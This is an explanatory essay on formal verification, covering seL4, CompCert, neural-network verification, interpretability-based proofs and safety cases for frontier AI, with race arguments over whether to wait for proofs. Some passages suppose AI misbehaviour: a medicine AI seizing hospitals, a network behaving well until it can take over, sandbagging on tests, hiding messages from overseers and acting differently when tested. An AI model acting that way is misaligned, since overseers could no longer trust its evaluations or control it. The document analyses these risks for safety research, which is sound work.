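A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, written in 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets a full specification of its behaviour.

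They wrote the specification at two levels. The abstract one describes the effect of each request to the kernel, and the executable one adds the algorithms and data structures. They proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows. The theorem covers every program that might run on the kernel, including malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

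Most of the effort went into invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, and a new feature has to preserve all of them. When the team added interrupts and address spaces, re-verifying the kernel took another 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time already spent on the proof. Re-verifying it after adding a simple new request took less than a week.

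The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years including design and programming. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. Each verified line required on average about 27 lines of proof and more than half a working day. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years.

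Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure. These counts show how many simple faults can go unnoticed in ordinary use, though they aren't a fair comparison of proof with testing because nobody had tried to test the kernel exhaustively.

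The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors that is no longer necessary, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | It handles entry to and exit from the kernel. |
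| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The proof starts once the kernel is in memory and in a valid state. |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Mistakes there could change what the kernel reads from memory. |
| No device misuses direct access to memory | Such a device could overwrite the kernel. |
| The hardware works as modelled | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can invalidate the conclusion. |
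| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak (secrecy proof only) | It leaves out timing, so the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. |

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in mature versions of the kernel that had no proof, and small defects in every kind of unverified code that the proof relies on. This is the project's account of its own work, but the code is public and many people have had a reason to attack it.

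### Bugs in verified compilers and distributed systems

Outsiders have tested other verified programs more aggressively. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler that produced that version was probably at fault.

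"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC, among the most widely used compilers, compiled a comparison incorrectly, so the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its transformations preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more failures came from an incomplete model of the processor. CompCert had put numbers such as −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can't go below −32,768. (The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.)

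The middle part of a compiler rewrites programs to make them run faster. In that part, the testers found 49 bugs in GCC, 75 in LLVM and none in CompCert. By early 2011, after six processor-years of testing, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find any wrong code. By then, its main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of the testers' reports.

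*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the bugs found in CompCert were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. This record is good enough for some demanding users. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers use CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

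*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes. Distributed systems are notoriously hard to program because several computers have to stay consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers looked for bugs for more than eight months and found 16.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
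| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer connecting verified code to the network and operating system | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when only part of one had arrived. |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs as verified. |
| The specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once. |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

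By contrast, even mature unverified distributed systems had many protocol bugs. The faulty parts of the verified systems were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the code the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore build a testing kit aimed at those parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

In each of these cases, proof seems to have eliminated the errors it covered. The evidence is itself empirical, coming from years of use and testing that found no errors in the proved code. "Formally verified" therefore means little without a list of assumptions, which testers can use to decide where to look for errors. The bugs in the verification tools are the most worrying, since a developer could rely on a proof that doesn't exist.

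### Proving a bound on a two-neuron network

The people who verified these programs could specify what a kernel or compiler should do. Researchers who want to prove something about a trained network usually choose a more modest property, such as the output staying above zero for a certain range of inputs.

Take a network that receives one number x, perhaps a sensor reading, and has two neurons, a and b:

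```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
output = a − b − 0.5
```

If the output is positive, the network's answer is "safe". For x = 1, the neurons give a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 0.5 and the answer is "safe". To prove that the answer stays the same when x is anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, we can push the whole interval through the network:

1. Since x is between 0.8 and 1.2, so is a.
2. x − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2. Replacing negative values with zero puts b between 0 and 0.2.
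3. The output is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. It is highest when a is large and b is small, which gives 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The output is always at least 0.1, so the answer is "safe" for all the infinitely many values in the interval.

If we widen the input interval to between 0.6 and 1.4, the same steps give an output between −0.3 and 0.9. This doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the output range includes negative numbers. But the network is still safe, since its true output lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because the method combined the value of a at x = 0.6 with the value of b at x = 1.4, and x can't have both values at once.

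We can repair the proof by splitting the interval at x = 1, where b starts to rise above zero. Below that point, b is zero and the output is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above it, a is between 1 and 1.4 and b is between 0 and 0.4, so the output is between 0.1 and 0.9. The output is positive in both parts, which completes the proof.

Splitting also makes exact verification hard. Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of networks with such neurons is NP-complete. A method that worked quickly on every such network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists think none exists.

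That result is about the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. The Reluplex tool splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. Katz and his co-authors used it on networks of 300 neurons each, developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

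### The networks in the 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. For 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 11 teams and 30 sets of problems, with 553 networks and 3,618 separate problems. These are some of the networks:

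| Task | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A tool may run out of time before it proves anything about a submitted network. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, came with only 18 problems and a total of six hours to solve them. It is still far larger than the 2017 networks, which had 300 neurons each, but far smaller than a large language model, which also produces long texts instead of a single label.

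A typical problem consists of an image, a network and a small number ε. The tool has to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel alters the label, or find a change that does. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If it claims that a property fails, it has to produce an input that shows this. If it claims to have a proof, the organisers check the claim against counterexamples from other tools. A claimed proof is therefore only as reliable as the tool that produced it, and one set of problems exists mainly to catch tools that claim to have proved false properties.

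One entry in the proof competition, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if it samples and searches the inputs and finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are empirical predictions rather than proofs.

Machine arithmetic is a problem for networks too, as it was for the absolute-value function. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but networks run on numbers with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues explain that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a violation may depend on which software runs the network. They specified one software version so that everyone would get the same result, but acknowledge that this doesn't settle which answer is right in general.

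### What a smoothing certificate promises

Another method, randomized smoothing, works on much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an image, the system adds random noise to each of many copies, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an answer that led by a large margin must remain the most common.

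If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning answer appears on at least a share p of noisy copies, the answer can't change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

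The formula for R is a theorem, but p is estimated by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, then by the formula for a run of passed tests, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.007% of all noisy copies would give a different one. This makes R about 3.8σ. Certifying twice that distance would take hundreds of trillions of copies. So a smoothing certificate is part proof and part prediction, and it applies to the system that takes the vote, not to the network on its own.

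Cohen and his co-authors could certify the correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. An image of the usual size consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them would shift each by about a third of one brightness step on a 255-step scale.

All these certificates are local, meaning that they cover only small changes to one particular input. They don't establish that the original answer was right, so the medicine AI could have a certificate for every patient and still be choosing drugs by the manufacturer's profit. They also wouldn't cover a chance to take over the country's hospitals, because that is not a small change to an earlier input. With text, it is difficult even to say which changes should leave the answer the same, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit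 that ought to change it.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well a network performs across all its possible inputs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a short list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

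The simplest proof of the network's accuracy runs it on every list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact figure but takes a lot of computation, and would be impossible in practice for a language model. A shorter proof has to draw on an understanding of how the network works. These networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Someone who knows this can measure how much more attention the network pays to each number than to smaller ones, and assume the worst case for everything else. One group of these proofs takes work proportional to 64^3 (about 262,000) instead of 64^4 (about 16.8 million).

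The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism and gave weaker bounds. The bounds were stronger when the understanding was more accurate. The length of a proof and the strength of its bound can therefore be used to test how good an explanation of a network is.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had already published explanations of how such networks do this, but Wu and colleagues could not get any useful bound from them. With a more complete explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time it took to try every input. The time saved was modest, but the proofs showed that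 explanations people had found convincing were incomplete.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. No explanation of a network accounts for every weight, and the unexplained part looks like noise. A proof has to assume that this noise is always as harmful as possible, so the bound gets weaker at every step and, in a large network, might soon guarantee nothing.

### Heuristic arguments

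The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for a method between proof and testing. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes *heuristic arguments*, in which the first estimate of a quantity assumes that its parts are unrelated, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection.

Suppose a network's answer is right unless 100 unexplained errors add up to −4 or less, and each error is either +0.1 or −0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them being negative, which gives a total of −10, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. A total of −4 or less requires at least 70 negative errors. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of that is about one in 25,000.

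This estimate isn't a guarantee, though most people would find it reasonable. If a single cause makes all the errors negative together, the estimate is much too low. A network that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to take over might contain such a cause. Unlike testing, the estimate doesn't depend on having observed the failure. However, somebody has to find the connection inside the network, and an argument that includes only the connections favouring its conclusion can be misleading.

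So far this method works only on very small or simple networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare output. Some methods searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected the estimate for that search. Others modelled the network's internal activity, which is closer to what ARC has in mind. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, but the search methods did best.

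ARC now aims for heuristic estimates that are at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as a challenge. The largest network that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They worked hard on one with 432 but did not fully understand it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

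Some writers doubt that any of this could ever succeed for advanced AI, because of theorems about the limits of computation. The best known is Rice's theorem, from 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Never printing a dangerous recipe is one such property. Alfonseca and colleagues proved a similar result about harmful programs.

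Despite Rice's theorem, a verifier can be right whenever it gives a yes or no answer, provided it may also answer "I don't know". Developers can also write programs for which a proof is possible. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 this way, for instance by keeping device drivers out of the kernel and letting interrupts occur only at a few points.

A proof can even cover a system that contains an AI nobody understands, if every output of the AI has to pass a gatekeeper like the one ARIA planned. Any proof about the gatekeeper then holds whatever the AI computes.

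A single run of a trained network always ends after a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many inputs of a given size, so the obstacle to proof is the time it would take to check them, as in the NP-completeness result. Rice's theorem isn't the relevant limit for such a run, but it becomes relevant when an AI can write and run programs of its own.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, lists Rice's theorem as one of several obstacles, but relies mostly on a regress in which every verifier needs another verifier to check it. He concludes, correctly, that we can never be 100% sure of a proof, only increasingly sure. The total doubt about a proof therefore includes doubt about the checker, but the regress doesn't make that doubt large. CompCert's record suggests that accidental bugs in proof checkers rarely lead people to believe false theorems.

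A more recent claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each action of an AI as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output has to obey. He proves that for any sound formal system and any sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

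"x obeys the policy, *and* the complexity of x is greater than n".

The proof supposes that the system could prove, for some x and a large n, that x has no description as short as n. A program could then search through all the system's proofs until it found such a statement, and print the x in it. The program would need only a fixed number of digits plus enough to write down n. For large n, that would make it a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

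Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe actions above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement says both that an action is safe and that its complexity is above a limit, and the claim about complexity is what makes it unprovable. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, and adding a claim about safety doesn't change much.

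A verifier can certify an action without measuring the complexity of the input. Suppose that the medicine AI must never prescribe more than 10 milligrams of a drug. It receives a patient record containing a million random digits and prescribes 5 milligrams. The record has enormous complexity, but the verifier only has to check that 5 is less than 10, and it can do this for every such record.

Hasan sensibly recommends that each action come with its own proof. But if the theorem had really shown that a formal system can't prove certain actions safe, those actions couldn't come with a proof in that system either. For policies that are themselves undecidable, some safe actions may have no proof, but this was already known from the work of Gödel and Rice.

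### Proofs written by AI

The expert work required has been a bigger obstacle in practice than any of these theorems, because few companies would spend more than half a day on each line of code. AI systems have started to change this, since they can write long proofs and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones.

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, a language whose checker confirms every step. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how the primes are distributed. Gauss took three weeks, with some guidance from experts, and the proof is about 25,000 lines long. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had started a project in January 2024 to prove the same theorem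 in Lean, and had made only partial progress after 18 months.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that it meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny is easier partly because its automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps. On an older set of Dafny tasks, which supply the program and require only that the proof be completed, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs are far smaller than a kernel. The models have improved a great deal since the study.

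AI models can also write the tools that verify networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code, and it came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Neither Vibecheck nor the other tools have been proved correct, so a high score shows only that a tool rarely or never gave an answer that another tool could refute.

In 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger experiment in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* His colleague Kim Morrison had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data-compression program, in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so people still have to test whether the program compresses anything.

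Proofs about the software around an AI may be useful sooner than proofs about the AI itself. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most to secure AI systems. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. They describe it as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending out data without authorisation. The paper discloses that one co-author runs a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could profit from the recommendation. Still, engineers can write down a rule against unauthorised data transfers, and a proof that the rule holds would need to cover only the software that controls what leaves the machine and the hardware that software runs on.

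## Which standard to require before a system is built or released

Engineers can prove that the software around an AI follows some rules, but nobody can yet prove that the AI itself will behave well. Anyone who can allow or forbid such a system has to decide whether to wait for a proof. The unproved system may fail if they go ahead, but if they wait, someone less careful may build one first.

### The race objection

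In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls looking back in 2002 at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that the risk he had argued for accepting would have killed him. He concluded that he should have told himself, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Shane Legg objected in the comments. He thought a solution to Friendliness would take longer than the first powerful AGI, and that people who looked for a solution without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine anyway, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful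 AGI as safe as possible, because a provably safe design would be of little use if an earlier AGI had already killed everyone.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness isn't a module that someone can add to an AGI. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall", which is just as high for people who are short of time. He may well be right, but that doesn't answer Legg's question of what to do if nobody solves the problem in time.

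Another commenter turned Legg's objection into the rule that developers should keep researching until going ahead has a better expected result than further research. The rule is sensible in principle but easy to abuse, because every developer in a race can argue for cutting precautions on the grounds that its rivals are even more reckless. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that this argument isn't wrong in itself, but goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

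### A 40% chance of 40% safety

Sotala and a co-author, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), put numbers on the objection. ("SI" is the Singularity Institute.) They would rather have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety than a 10% chance of achieving full safety. If "40% safety" means that the finished AI has a 40% chance of turning out well, the two plans compare like this:

imperfect safety: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

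proof: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

They also doubted that the second plan could provide full safety. Anyone who implements a proved design has to make compromises that the proof doesn't cover, so the result would need the same protections as an unproved AI.

Yudkowsky answered that he had seen many safety ideas whose inventors might have given them a 40% chance of working, but that he knew had no chance. His main reason was that risk accumulates over a billion self-modifications. He also thought that people who are content with 40% stop thinking before they discover that their real chance is close to zero. He advised them to pick a subproblem small enough that they could solve it and know that they had.

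The imperfect plan is better only if the AI it produces has more than a 25% chance of turning out well, since 0.40 × 0.25 is 0.10. Sotala and his co-author accepted that they might be wrong if unproved designs had a 99% chance of exploding into something unfriendly, which would make the imperfect plan worth only 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.004. But they added that an intuitive estimate of 99% really amounts to 70%. At a 70% chance of failure, the plan is worth 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.12, which is slightly more than 0.10. So the choice depends on how much to trust Yudkowsky's judgement of designs that nobody had built.

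The calculation also assumes that the outcome is certain to be bad if the chosen plan isn't ready in time. If somebody else's AI instead has a chance r of turning out well in that case, aiming for a proof is worth 0.10 + 0.9r and the other plan is worth 0.16 + 0.6r. The two are equal when r is 20%. Above that, aiming for a proof is better, because beating the rivals with a system that has only a 40% chance of being safe gains too little.

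The post recommended working on both plans at once, with the Singularity Institute concentrating on theory because almost nobody else was. That seems right for research, where different people can try different things, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to approve or reject a particular system.

### How long a proof is worth waiting for

A regulator's choice also depends on how quickly others are moving. Let h be the chance in any year that somebody else launches a disastrous AI. Let s be the chance that the unproved system turns out well if its makers launch it now, and suppose a proof would raise that chance to 95%. Waiting T years for the proof is better if

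(1 − h)^T × 0.95 > s.

The table shows the longest wait that is worthwhile.

| Chance that the unproved system turns out well | h = 30% | h = 10% | h = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2.4 years | 8 years | 86 years |
| 1% | 13 years | 43 years | 453 years |

Legg's view belongs near the top left and Yudkowsky's near the bottom. An international agreement that holds everyone back would move both to the right, so people who disagree completely about unproved designs can still agree that such an agreement would be valuable.

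The table assumes that the proof eventually arrives. If it never does, waiting for it means never building the system, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is much better than building a superintelligence with present methods.

A voluntary pause by a leading developer was hypothetical in 2008, but OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. In August it said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, to gather more evidence of alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the time that it was "a good time to slow down". In September OpenAI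 halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

These pauses show that a company can stop even while racing its competitors. But they lasted only days or weeks, whereas proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years. OpenAI used the time to improve its containment and monitoring, which is the sort of imperfect safety Sotala and his co-author had in mind.

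Longer pauses would probably need rivals to cooperate. When OpenAI cancelled a release in September, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next large models until the end of the year. Because of possible legal problems, he asked it to do so without announcing or promising anything, but a rival has little reason to rely on a pause that hasn't been promised.

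### "Definitely won't work"

According to MIRI's 2013 slogan, a Friendly AI "definitely won't work" without a proof. If that is true, the chance s that a system works without a proof is zero, and any wait for a proof is worthwhile.

Proving a program correct doesn't change the program, so it can be correct without a proof. The slogan must therefore be a prediction about how often unproved systems work, and it needs evidence.

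The seL4 team found 160 defects in a very small kernel. Suppose each defect in an AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being fatal. A system with 160 defects would have a 20% chance (0.99^160) of having no fatal defect, and a system with a thousand would have a 0.004% chance. If the AI also rewrites itself, the accumulated risk from those changes lowers the odds further.

To get from there to "definitely", MIRI would have to show that an unproved AI contains many potentially fatal faults, that nobody could repair them in time, and that only proof can find them. The last is the hardest to believe. Engineers find many faults through testing, review and simpler designs, and MIRI's own article calls proof a "useful complement" to testing. If a proof covers only the top layer of an AI, as Muehlhauser suggested, the layers underneath have to be good enough without one.

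A law that simply required proof would also be incomplete, because a developer could satisfy it with something as useless as a function that always returns 7. The regulator would have to specify which theorem must be proved, and nobody knows how to state that theorem for friendliness.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a tolerable rate of failure and accept several kinds of evidence that a design will meet it, rather than requiring a proof of safety.

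The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours was derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10^7 hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

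Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test a complete system to that limit. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail, in tests and in service, and calculate how often the whole system will fail. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails once in 10,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in 10^12 hours, provided the failures are independent. They were not independent in 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the debris disabled all three systems.

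Aviation regulators approve software based on how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, without requiring a measured failure rate. The rules are strictest where a fault could bring down the aircraft. Since the early 2010s, the industry's standard has allowed formal proof to replace some of the tests, so proof serves as one kind of evidence about one part of the aircraft.

Operating history then provides a check on the whole. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis for the 737 MAX that pilots would recognise a certain fault and correct it within seconds. Two crews did not, and 346 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, acknowledges in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that aviation learnt through accidents, and urges the AI industry not to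 wait for a catastrophe. AI developers can investigate every incident, as aviation does, but they can't rely on regulators to correct a fatal assumption after an accident if the first accident could kill everybody.

Nuclear regulators have to rely even more on calculation. The American goal is that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have been badly damaged, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the designs and rules differed and a single tsunami accounts for three of the five. But calculations that treated the three Fukushima reactors as separate risks would have missed the chance of one event damaging all three.

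The safety case for the British nuclear station Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, combined different kinds of evidence. A computer system shuts down the reactor if something goes wrong, and its target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with tests alone takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The assessors also used mathematical tools to compare the code with its specification, and the station has a second shutdown system that doesn't depend on software. This approach was feasible because the system's task was well understood, the system was rarely needed, and the reliability target was modest.

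### How a safety case works

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long presented such a mixture of evidence in a safety case (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A large claim normally rests on smaller ones.

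Here is a short safety case for the medicine AI, with invented numbers:

```
CLAIM      In a year of 100,000 orders, no more than about one
           dangerous overdose will reach a patient.

ARGUMENT   Every overdose is either above the drug's listed maximum
           or within it but too much for this patient.
           Claims 1 and 2 cover these two cases.

The first claim is that no order above the listed maximum leaves the computer. The evidence for it is a machine-checked proof about the program that sends orders, together with tests of the hardware that runs this program.

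CLAIM 2    Within the maximum, no more than about one dangerous order
           a year gets past the pharmacists.
EVIDENCE   30,000 test cases in which the AI made no dangerous order.
           A trial in which pharmacists stopped nine bad orders in ten.
```

The proof supports claim 1. It holds however the AI chooses its drugs, because it concerns only the program that sends the orders. The tests support claim 2. With no failures in 30,000 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit is one dangerous order in 10,000. At that rate, a year of 100,000 orders would include 10 dangerous ones, and one would get through if the pharmacists stopped nine in ten.

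Setting out the argument this way lets a critic challenge specific claims. The pharmacists in the trial may have been checking doctors' mistakes, and the AI's mistakes may look more plausible. If pharmacists stop only half of the AI's mistakes, five dangerous orders a year could reach patients and the case fails. A critic could also point out that the top claim leaves out patients who get too little of a drug and the possibility that the AI takes control of the hospitals.

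The developers need a different kind of argument to address the risk of an AI takeover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three. The developers can argue that the AI isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that their safeguards would stop it, or that it won't use its capabilities to cause one.

While an AI is weak, tests can give fairly good evidence that it can't do something, as long as the testers bring out its full abilities. But a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, developers can claim more than their evidence supports. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* criticises OpenAI for concluding too confidently that one of its models can't do steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text).

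Once the model is capable enough, the developers have to rely on safeguards. A proof can help if the safeguard is a program that enforces a precise rule, as in claim 1. The argument that the AI won't misuse its abilities is the hardest to support, because an AI that is waiting for an opportunity can pass the same tests as a friendly one.

Lee and colleagues explain why AI developers can't just copy a safety case from aviation. Aircraft designers start with precise specifications and known failure modes, and the approved design stays fixed until someone changes it. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and they often have no agreed correct answers to score it against. If a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may also change that model without notice, and the company's safety case would then describe the old version.

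### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of themselves

Most developers' safety policies began as what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until specified protections are in place. The capability marks the point at which the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm.

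According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, whereas an aircraft regulator would want to know what probability counts as sufficient.

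GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that the model was safe because it was incapable of such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on how the model responds to restrictions, whether it deceives users and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, along with evaluations by outside groups. Its headings refer to evaluations, forecasts and assessments, but not to proofs.

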